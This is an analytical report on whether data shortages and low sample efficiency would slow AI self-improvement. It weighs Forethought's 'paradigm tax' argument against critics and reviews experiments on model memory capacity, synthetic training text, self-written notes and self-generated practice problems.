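Forethought uses "paradigm tax" to mean the delay when AI invents methods that nobody has written about. The argument depends on what AI will be like when the intelligence explosion starts, which Forethought puts at the point where a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI from after 2020. By then, AI would probably be far ahead of people in speed and numbers but still behind in sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to acquire a fact or skill. Current language models learn from between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

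AI would match human researchers partly because people have written so much about today's methods, such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. It could fall below human level on techniques it had invented itself, because it would have only a few AI-written papers to learn from.

A laboratory could have AI write an equally large and varied set of examples, but that takes compute, and synthetic text often teaches less well than human text. It could also avoid new methods that look promising, but that would narrow the search and slow progress too. Missing data stops slowing progress once models learn efficiently enough. Forethought credits Carl Shulman with the point that AI should eventually learn new methods better than people do, because thousands of copies can practise in parallel, while no human has ten years' experience with a new technique.

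One reader of Forethought's essay objected that the explosion may not be able to start before then. The reader argued that research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, has to keep up with a moving frontier, and that a learner that needs huge amounts of data cannot acquire this taste fast enough. The essay's partial answer is that people would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. Without people, AI would need constant checking and huge amounts of extra reasoning. This would slow it considerably, but it might still reach parity because of its advantages elsewhere. Cheap inference could then make up for some missing data.

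### Testing the equal handicap

Forethought defends its conclusion about acceleration in the same way for both the ceiling and the tax. Two successive improvements above the ceiling both take longer because neither can draw on a stock of human expertise. But the later one is slowed no more than the earlier one, so if it would have been quicker without the slowdown, it still is.

The arithmetic is correct as long as missing data slows every improvement by the same proportion. Suppose three improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with plenty of data. If missing data makes each take 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. If the multiplier instead grows by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, each improvement takes about 18 months. The table continues both cases to six improvements and adds one in which the multiplier grows more slowly.

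| Handicap from missing data | First three improvements, in months | Total for six | Does progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3 | 33 | Yes |
| 50 per cent every time | 18, 12, 8 | 49 | Yes |
| Multiplier starts at 1.5 and grows by a fifth each time | 18, 14.4, 11.5 | 66 | Yes |
| Multiplier starts at 1.5 and grows by half each time | 18, 18, 18 | 108 | No |

If AI passes the ceiling partway through, so that the 50 per cent handicap begins only with the second improvement, the improvements take 12, 12 and 8 months. Acceleration pauses for one step and then resumes, which is what Forethought means by a one-time slowdown.

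Acceleration continues as long as the handicap grows more slowly than the steps would otherwise shrink. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. A handicap that grew by about 32 per cent per doubling would cancel that acceleration, since 1/0.76 is about 1.32.

Forethought shows that successive improvements suffer equally from the loss of human expertise, but not that replacing that expertise takes the same resources each time. Harder tasks may take longer to build and check, and training a model to run projects that last months may mean waiting months for each result. Nathan Lambert observes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that every subsequent task is getting more expensive to solve. The paradigm tax could also grow for a while. The first new methods will probably be variations on the Transformer,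 so the old tutorials will still help a little, but later methods may have nothing in common with it. The tax would stop growing once the old writing was useless.

Forethought could reply that r already includes the rising difficulty of research. But researchers estimated r from years when developers could collect human text and hire experts, so their estimate may understate how quickly data gets harder to make from scratch. Each generation of AI should also write and check data better than the last, which would counter that trend.

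*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions guesses that laboratories use around 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. If that share is right, everything else stays the same and time rises in proportion to compute, generating data would have to take 3.5 times as much compute to lengthen a step by 50 per cent. To keep every step at 18 months, successive steps would have to use 3.5, then about 7, then about 13 times as much compute for data as they would without the shortage. The compute needed could rise that fast, but nobody has evidence that it will. This rough calculation also leaves out time spent waiting for real events, which more compute cannot shorten.

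Forethought says it would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the explosion take more than twice as long. In the table, a handicap that grows by a fifth each time is enough to double the total time. The estimate of "fairly minor" slowdowns is therefore a judgement about how fast the handicap grows, and the argument about equal steps does not support it.

### What transfers between fields

Even if AI becomes superhuman at AI research, it might know little about law or drug development. Forethought answers that a learning algorithm can work in many fields even when a network trained with it works in only one. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people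 use it to learn string theory.

Forethought expects AI researchers to look for an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does. They could develop it on mathematics and code, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems. They would keep only what also worked on those tasks.

The examples on Forethought's list support the claim that learning algorithms transfer to new fields, but they are weaker evidence that efficient learning does. AlphaZero had to play a vast number of new games to learn each board game, and Transformers needed large new datasets of images and sound. Only humans, among the examples listed, learn new fields from little data.

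Reed doubts that sample efficiency would help much, because for most jobs the relevant data does not exist. The internet has plenty of writing about how to run a company or win an election but few step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Dominion, a popular card game, has plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude can write persuasively about the game but doesn't play it well. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

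Forethought accepts that someone would have to collect this data but thinks it could happen fast. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of that job. Companies might refuse to share what makes them competitive, so Forethought suggests training a separate model for each company, which only that company could use. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

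Four months is enough for one round of recording if everyone cooperates, but Reed expects several rounds. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first round would take months and fail, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use such data. He thinks these delays would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

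### Expert demonstrations in every field

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks better and more plentiful data has been the main source of recent AI progress. He explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. If it never does, experts have to show it how to solve the problem. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up scoring guides. Data companies even advertise for people to turn old files into polished Word documents.

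Patel also points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can easily imitate a model's data by copying its outputs, whereas training tricks stay hidden. The short gap fits his view, but published research and employees who change jobs could also help competitors catch up.

He calculates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. Larger models do learn more from each token, but size cannot close a gap like that. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted this formula to a model's prediction error:

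error = constant + p/N^0.34 + q/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and p and q are fitted numbers. When a developer splits a compute budget optimally between weights and data, the N term is about 82 per cent as large as the D term. An infinitely large model would remove the N term, so the D term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten.

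This rules out bigger versions of current models as a route to human sample efficiency, but not the new learning algorithms that Forethought expects AI to discover. Patel asks whether AI could solve the remaining research problems without human-level sample efficiency, but does not answer the question in his essay.

### What a model cannot simulate

Sceptics quoted by Transformer see a circular problem in using simulated practice to get around missing data. They argue that AI does not understand messy real situations well enough to simulate them, and will not until it has data from them.

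The objection that missing data would slow or stop self-improvement is too broad, because AI systems can generate their own data in fields with known rules. AlphaZero needed only the rules of chess to generate its practice games, and a system that writes code can run it to see what it does. Building a simulator requires knowing how the world responds to an action, which can be much easier than knowing which action is best.

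Sometimes a model can learn a simulator from a little real experience. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes EfficientZero, a system that would probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had played for two hours. For every step in the real game, it practises on dozens of simulated ones. Dwarkesh Patel hopes that language models could rehearse real jobs in a similar way, but he calls the idea much more speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

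The objection is stronger where the response depends on people. Reed argues that information about what customers or voters will choose does not exist until they choose, so even perfect past data would not contain it. Without that feedback, a system could keep raising its test scores but get no better at the job. He cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems.

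Patel adds that a clear result is not enough if the task is hard to repeat. It is easy to check whether an AI agent has bought the right item online, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of websites, but this still takes a lot of human work. They cannot restart an election, a court case or a new business a thousand times to see which decision made the difference.

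### How much of AI research a model can practise

A software explosion needs AI to be good at AI research, but most of Reed's essay is about other work. He accepts that coding is an exception and that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. In his interview with Transformer, he extends the argument to AI research, which also involves tacit skills (those experts have but cannot fully write down), such as research taste and coordinating dozens of projects. Some of his examples don't apply to a software explosion, which uses a roughly fixed stock of chips, so AI would not have to learn TSMC's work first.

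The remaining examples are harder to dismiss, and Forethought concedes a similar point. Data on code is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to generalize poorly, laboratories may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of a complex job. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading laboratories, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits their supply. For instance, to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, he needs experts at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire.

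Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more optimistic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), he suggests giving a model eight chips and asking it to train small language or image models as well as it can. Success is easy to measure, partial progress is visible, and most improvements can be combined. Laboratories could produce many such tasks, and he expects the transfer of skills to full-scale research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

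Patel replied that some discoveries are harder to practise. The idea that model performance follows predictable scaling laws was extremely useful, but testing it took longer and cost more than making one small model train faster. Greenblatt thinks machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thinks current systems mainly lack a feel for which experiments and training methods will work, and that they are improving at that too. Patel concluded that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that AI could make several years of progress in one, though he still had some doubts.

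### Where the evidence points

Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Both think that AI will need new discoveries, that current models learn far less efficiently than people, and that real-world trials will take time even with very capable AI. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible. Optimists expect AI to start transforming the world within months of taking over its own research, while sceptics talk of five years, twenty years or longer.

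The most important dispute for the next few years is over how well reinforcement learning generalizes, which Patel calls an open empirical question. Reed cites the environment builder Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. He takes this as evidence that models gain skills one at a time. The evidence is weak, because a laboratory would pay for a profitable skill even if its models generalized fairly well.

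There is even less evidence on how soon sample efficiency will improve. Forethought argues that humans are proof that higher sample efficiency is possible and that AI companies will have strong incentives to achieve it. But Forethought admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has risen so far, and Patel sees no clear progress in recent years. The expectation of rapid improvement depends on future AI systems that do research finding something that human researchers have not.

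On balance, the evidence favours Forethought's view that missing data would not stop self-improvement in the parts of AI research that a computer can score. Reed and Patel have the better case for work whose results depend on people or take months to appear, because neither faster researchers nor cheaper inference will produce those results sooner. Research taste could belong to either group. A laboratory could find out which by training successive models on some kinds of research task, testing them on others, and recording how much new data and expert time each model needed to reach the same standard. If those amounts rose with each generation, Forethought's assumption of an equal handicap would be wrong.

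## Experiments on finding and filling gaps in what a model knows

Forethought's "paradigm tax" depends on how hard it is to get a small amount of text into a model's weights. Researchers have measured this by training models in various ways on documents they had not absorbed, then asking questions without the documents present. Most of these experiments use models with about eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and test recall of facts more than skill.

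### How much a weight can hold

A model might lack a fact because it has run out of room to store it. To measure how much models can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained models from scratch on sentences stating these details and calculated how many bits of this information each model had stored. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One person's details come to about 47 bits, because there are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers.

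Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight after enough training. At that rate, a billion weights could hold the facts about roughly 40 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion weights could hold everything in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

"Long enough" meant that training included each fact 1,000 times. With only 100 exposures, the model stored 1 bit per weight. Exposures are different from passes through the data, since one pass through Wikipedia might include the capital of the United States 1,000 times but an obscure scientist's birthday once.

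How much useful knowledge a model stores also depends on the other data it is trained on. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting the same marker at the start of every useful passage, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

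Allen-Zhu and Li also tested two ways of making models cheaper to run. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. Developers who compress a model that is already at capacity that far may therefore create new gaps in what it knows. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its weights for each token, lost much less capacity. One with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its weights at a time, and its capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

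Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much better each model could compress strings it had seen. Their figure includes any trace of the data, whereas the 2-bit figure includes only facts stated in ordinary sentences. With real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less and learned more of the text's general patterns.

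At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size that Meta trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text compresses well, but most of the detail still can't fit in the model.

Estimates of how many weights a model needs to store real knowledge vary much more than estimates of how many bits each weight can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. That is about 140 times the size that Allen-Zhu and Li consider enough for Wikipedia and the textbooks. The smaller number of passes explains perhaps a factor of two of the difference.

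### Why a rare fact goes missing

Lack of capacity does not explain most of the gaps in what a model knows if the model has capacity to spare. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models reproduce more of their training text when the text appeared more often, the model is larger, or the prompt is longer. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) reported that models struggle to learn "long tail" facts, which appear only rarely in the training data.

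A single sentence in the training data changes a model's weights very little, and training on trillions of later tokens changes them again. It also teaches the fact in only one form. Models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, say that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. Lecture notes, forum posts and programs provide this variety for popular subjects, but a newly invented training method would lack them.

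### Detecting the gap

Developers usually look for gaps in a model's factual knowledge by asking it questions whose answers they know. SimpleQA, from 2024, is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers 7.3 per cent of them correctly, and the version with 405 billion weights answers 17.1 per cent.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has the fact it needs. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) gave the small Llama model 3,449 SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia, each with the right article, and it still failed on 34 per cent. On FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial reports, it failed on 56 per cent even with the relevant report. Teaching it more facts would not fix those failures. Much of the problem was the small model's reading, since a Llama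 model with 70 billion weights failed on only 9 per cent of the Wikipedia questions when given the article.

A right answer also does not prove that the model knows the fact. Yang and colleagues used four-way multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25 per cent on average. Their untrained model scored 39.5 per cent, which is what it would get if it knew about 19 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest.

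Developers without an answer key can look for gaps by asking the model the same question many times. Twenty different birth dates for the same person in twenty attempts clearly indicate a gap. Developers can also use the model's confidence, either a number it states or the probability it assigns to its answer. Both methods miss errors that the model makes consistently. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, partly trained models gave fluent, plausible wrong answers. When asked who won an engineering award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. If it gave the same name every time, repeating the question would not reveal the gap.

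*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that training methods that reward a model for confidence or for agreeing with itself are limited by the model's existing ability to evaluate answers. How often these checks fail probably depends on the subject, and measuring it requires an answer key, which the checks are meant to replace.

Question sets also cover very little. The 3,449 questions draw on about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia's articles. In the experiments on filling gaps, researchers avoid having to find the gaps by choosing documents and questions in advance, so the results show how well a model learns something already identified as missing.

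### Rewriting the source

Continued pretraining, the obvious way to teach a model a document, works badly with small collections. Yang and colleagues tried it with 265 articles and short books from a reading test called QuALITY, 1.3 million tokens in all, and the model did worse afterwards. They suggest that the narrow range of text may have damaged the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms.

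The alternative, EntiGraph, turns the collection into a much larger one. A language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then gets the document again with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, so one document can yield many texts, each presenting the facts from a different angle. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens in this way, 350 times as many as in the source.

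After training on the synthetic text, Llama 3 8B scored 56.2 per cent without access to the documents, up from 39.5 per cent. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the amount of synthetic text doubled. Training on simple paraphrases helped much less, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

Some of the gain could have come from what GPT-4 already knew about the books, but GPT-4 scored only 51.3 per cent without them, less than the small model after training. Later experiments also got large gains with models that wrote their own training text.

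In Active Reading, the method of Lin and colleagues, the model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or quizzing itself, then applies each one to produce a new text. In one version, developers also tell it the kind of test it will face, such as a trivia competition. The comparison used about four billion generated words for each method. On the Wikipedia questions, the small Llama model scored 25.7 per cent with paraphrases, 47.9 with generated questions and answers, and 66.3 with Active Reading.

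Lin and colleagues think Active Reading worked better because its texts were more varied and repeated each other much less than the generated questions and answers did. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, because the questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts.

Active Reading was less impressive on the financial reports. It raised the overall score from 6.0 to 26.8 per cent, but the same model scored 44.4 per cent with the report in its prompt. The trained model could recall many figures but had more trouble with questions that required reasoning about them. A model may likewise have more trouble applying a new research method than describing it.

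### Training a model to write its own notes

SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues' system, comes closer to self-improvement because it trains the model to write better training data. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a passage and lists its implications, and the researchers call this list a self-edit. They train a copy of the model on the list and quiz the copy without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write lists like those that led to the best scores.

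Two rounds raised accuracy after studying one passage from 39.7 to 47.0 per cent, slightly better than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds added little, apparently because the model had already settled on breaking each passage into short, simple facts. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write the instructions for its own self-edits instead of following a template designed by people.

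SEAL needs a quiz for every passage it trains on, so it cannot yet learn from documents that come without one. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the quiz while the passage is still in its context.

### Overtaking retrieval

These methods are an alternative to retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of generating text from the QuALITY collection, including EntiGraph and Active Reading. Even with 700 million tokens and a 70-billion-weight generator, the performance of all four levelled off below that of retrieval.

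Han and colleagues got past that point by mixing equal amounts of Active Reading documents and generated questions with explained answers. They hypothesize that a model learns facts mainly from the documents and learns how to recall them mainly from the questions. To test this, they combined documents about the QuALITY stories with questions about medical records. Even with these unrelated questions, the model did better on the stories than with documents alone. Questions about the stories helped even more.

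The mixture scored 67.0 per cent and retrieval about 65.3. Asking the generator to focus each document on a particular question raised the lead over retrieval from 2.6 to 4.4 per cent. Across two models and three collections, the full method beat retrieval in five of six cases.

| Method and test | Before training | Training on the raw documents | Training on synthetic text | Document or search results in the prompt |
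|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, QuALITY | 39.5% | Below 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Active Reading, Wikipedia questions | 7.4% | 15.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, financial reports | 6.0% | 10.5% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| SEAL, one passage | 32.7% | 33.5% | 47.0% | Not compared |
| SEAL, 200 passages | 32.7% | 32.2% | 43.8% | Not compared |

Whether a better model writes better training text matters a great deal for self-improvement, but the evidence conflicts. Lin and colleagues found that their small model learned less from text written by a 70-billion-weight model (62.3 per cent) than from its own (66.3 per cent). They suspect that a model learns best from text close to what it already understands. Han and colleagues found that the larger generator made almost no difference to questions and answers, but improved documents by 4.5 per cent on average and substantially helped their mixture.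 The benefit therefore depends on the recipe, and a laboratory that upgrades its generator but keeps an old recipe may gain nothing.

### What new facts push out

Training a model on more facts can make it worse at recalling each one. SEAL's accuracy fell from 47.0 to 43.8 per cent when the model was trained on 200 passages together instead of one. When it was trained on passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined.

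Lin and colleagues had the same problem at a larger scale. When they added other Wikipedia articles to make the training set about 16 times as large, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. The larger set was still less than 2 per cent of Wikipedia. They restored accuracy by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, and by mixing in as much ordinary pretraining text as synthetic Wikipedia text. They do not know why ordinary text helps a model remember new facts.

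The remedy took forty times as much training to teach the model the same facts without losing them among all the others. Training steps on the original articles stayed at 5,000, but the total rose to 200,000, which raised the number of tokens from 21 billion to 839 billion.

For their final model, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from all six million Wikipedia articles and trained on a total of eight trillion, half of it ordinary text. The model's SimpleQA score rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent, which is higher than the score of Meta's 405-billion-weight model but far below the 66 per cent that the same method reached on a small part of Wikipedia. By the 2-bit estimate, a model of this size should have room for all of Wikipedia, so the difficulty seems to be in learning and recalling the facts.

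The score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also fell, from 54.4 to 48.6 per cent, and the score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 48.0 to 39.4 per cent. Most other scores changed little. Getting worse at mathematics and code would be a bad trade for a model used for AI research, though a laboratory could presumably add more of both to the training mix.

### The cost of teaching one collection

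Yang and colleagues' training run went through 455 million tokens twice and took about 41 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $830.

The run could have cost even less. It processed 6,090 tokens per second, which is only about 4 per cent of the chips' peak speed by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A well-tuned run at 40 per cent would have cost about $80.

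The cost of generation depends on the price per token. The table uses assumed prices per million generated tokens, which include the cost of processing the source documents in the prompts.

| Assumed price per million generated tokens | Generating 455 million tokens | Generation's share of the bill | Share if training ran at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $228 | 22% | 75% |
| $2 | $910 | 52% | 92% |
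| $10 | $4,550 | 85% | 98% |
| $30 | $13,650 | 94% | 99% |

At $10 per million, the total is about $5,400, or $20 per document and $320 per percentage point of accuracy gained. Later points cost more than earlier ones. If every doubling of the text adds the same number of points, each such gain costs twice as much as the last. The total excludes the cost of checking the generated text for errors.

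Yang and colleagues report paying more than $5,000 for GPT-4 Turbo to write 28 million tokens of questions and answers for a comparison. This came to about $180 per million tokens because the prompts were long and the output short. Training on that text in the same way would have cost about $50, so inference made up 99 per cent of the total.

Inference accounts for most of the cost when an expensive model writes the text and a small one learns from it. Its share can be smaller when a model writes its own training text. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so training on the text twice takes about six times as much, and generation would account for only a seventh of the total. Rereading the source for every new text raises inference's share. If the model reads 5,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, reading and writing together take about as much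 arithmetic as training. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than training, because it produces one token at a time.

With very large collections, training can take far more computation than generating the text. Lin and colleagues generated one trillion tokens, then trained on eight trillion. If the generator was the same size as the trained model, training took about 24 times as much computation as generation.

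Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, a student model with 1.7 billion weights needs 813 times as many synthetic tokens as there are in the source, while one with 14 billion needs 102 times as many. The larger model needs about an eighth of the generated text, but both need almost the same amount of training compute, estimated by multiplying weights by tokens. These figures extrapolate from curves measured up to 88 million tokens, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues to models with hundreds of billions of weights.

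These sums are small for a laboratory. Suppose its AI researchers invent a training method and describe it in 10 million tokens of papers and notes. At EntiGraph's ratio, a generator would write 3.5 billion tokens about it, which would cost $35,000 at $10 per million tokens. Forethought's paradigm tax would be very low if recalling the notes were all that mattered. But judging when a new method will work is much harder than answering the QuALITY questions, which are about stories and articles.

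### Leaving the fact outside the weights

Retrieval requires no training. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the search program found the right article for 99.6 per cent of the questions, and the base model then answered 60.4 per cent correctly. Most of the errors therefore occurred because the model misread the retrieved text. GPT-4 scored 86.1 per cent with the right article in its prompt.

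If retrieval adds 5,000 tokens to each prompt and input costs $1 per million tokens (again an assumed price), every question costs an extra half a cent. The $5,400 for training would pay for retrieval on about 1.1 million questions. A company that searches its contracts a few thousand times a month has little reason to train a model on them. Thousands of AI researchers who all need the same new method in every working session could quickly reach a million uses.

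Retrieval is also easier to keep up to date. Someone can replace a document in an index in seconds, and the next model can use the same index immediately. A laboratory has to teach the knowledge in a model's weights again to any successor it trains from scratch, although it can reuse the synthetic text and so pays to generate it only once.

Lin and colleagues argue that knowledge in the weights could have an advantage over looked-up text when a model has to connect many facts, or when a question gives few clues about what to search for. That is plausible for research, where the useful result may be in a paper nobody would think to look up. So far, though, their own financial test suggests the opposite, since the model reasoned better when it was given the report to read.

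A laboratory can combine retrieval with training. Retrieval with the EntiGraph-trained model scored 62.6 per cent, better than either method alone. Han and colleagues found that their training plus retrieval beat retrieval alone by 9.1 per cent on average. A missing fact that is already written down somewhere therefore seems unlikely to stop self-improvement, because the model can look it up at once and learn it later.

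### What rewriting cannot supply

EntiGraph adds no facts to its source. Yang and colleagues say that it "rearranges" knowledge into a form that is easier to learn. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model trained on both may still miss the link between A and C, and EntiGraph writes that link out. They describe the process with a formula for the share of all possible links that a model knows after t synthetic texts:

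share known ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t)

Here p is the share that the source states directly, and C is roughly the further share that follows from chains of stated links. The missing links fall into groups numbered k, where μ(k) is the fraction of missing links in group k and a(k) is the chance that one new text supplies a given link in that group. Links that can be reached in many ways are supplied early, while the others take far longer. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and the share known approaches p + C. More text will never supply a link that doesn't follow from anything in the source. The curve fits the measured accuracy well up to 455 million tokens.

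Suppose a laboratory's notes record that a training method fails with small batches of data, and that a new chip only has room for small batches. A generator can infer from them that the method will fail on that chip. But if nobody has tried the method on a model ten times larger, the notes do not contain the result, and the generator can only guess it.

New information has to come from people who already know it or, if nobody does, from experiments. Teaching a small model 265 documents costs $5,400, which would buy about 36 hours of expert time at $150 an hour, the rate OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers.

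In a small example from SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues had to find out by experiment which style of notes teaches Qwen2.5-7B best, because no document records it. Two rounds with 50 passages, and five self-edits per passage, make 500 trials. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to retrain and quiz a model, so the whole search would take four to six hours if the trials ran one after another. If each trial instead needed a day-long training run, the same search would take 500 days, or 500 times as many chips to finish in one day.

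## Experiments with tasks and environments that models make for themselves

Running a program can produce a result that no document contains, which rewriting a laboratory's notes cannot do. A computer can execute a few lines of code in a fraction of a second. Since 2025, several research groups have used such quick experiments to train models on problems that the models write themselves.

These systems have three parts. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and a checker marks which attempts are right. The proposer and solver usually start as the same model. Reinforcement learning rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. The solver learns nothing from a problem it always or never gets right, because every attempt gets the same score.

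The checker determines what the solver can learn. If it accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. Training also can't favor a better answer over a good one if the checker scores them the same. Researchers have tried using as checkers programs, votes among the model's own answers, and other models.

### Running the code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a model practise on small Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of these from the other two. For example, it might have to find an input that makes a program return 12. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to get the output, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning. The system discards programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

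If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight tries, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. The proposer does best by writing the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent on tests of coding and mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although the extra training used only coding tasks. The best rival of the same size, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6 per cent overall. Some of the gain probably came from bringing out what the model had already learned, since Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of its general 7B model scores 46.7 per cent overall.

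Larger coding models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On the kinds of problem they had practised, the smallest appeared to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points.

### Letting the model vote

Most mathematics questions don't come with a program that computes the answer, so Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a vote. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p is the share of answers that agree with the key, the proposer earns

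reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2| − penalty for repetition

The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these, and the next round begins.

According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds of training raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent on seven mathematics tests. The first round accounted for 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained, and a fourth round lowered the score to 46.5 per cent. Smaller models peaked earlier, the one with 0.6 billion weights after one round and the one with 1.7 billion after two.

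Other groups repeated the experiment and got almost the same final score but a smaller gain. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 46.2 to 49.1 per cent, and *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 44.3 to 48.4 per cent. The results differ mainly in the untrained model's score, so part of the original gain may reflect a low starting score.

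Training for more rounds makes the model worse. In Li and colleagues' run, the score fell to 34.6 per cent by round ten, far below that of the untrained model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. On a different test from Li's, accuracy peaked in round four and began to decline in round nine.

### How the vote goes wrong

Li and colleagues found that the filter favoured badly posed questions, which Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove because the answers to such questions rarely agree. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in round one to 39.5 per cent in round five, and only 27.6 per cent of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid. By these figures, an invalid question in round five was about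 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter selects questions on which the solver's answers are split, which can easily happen when a question is missing a condition.

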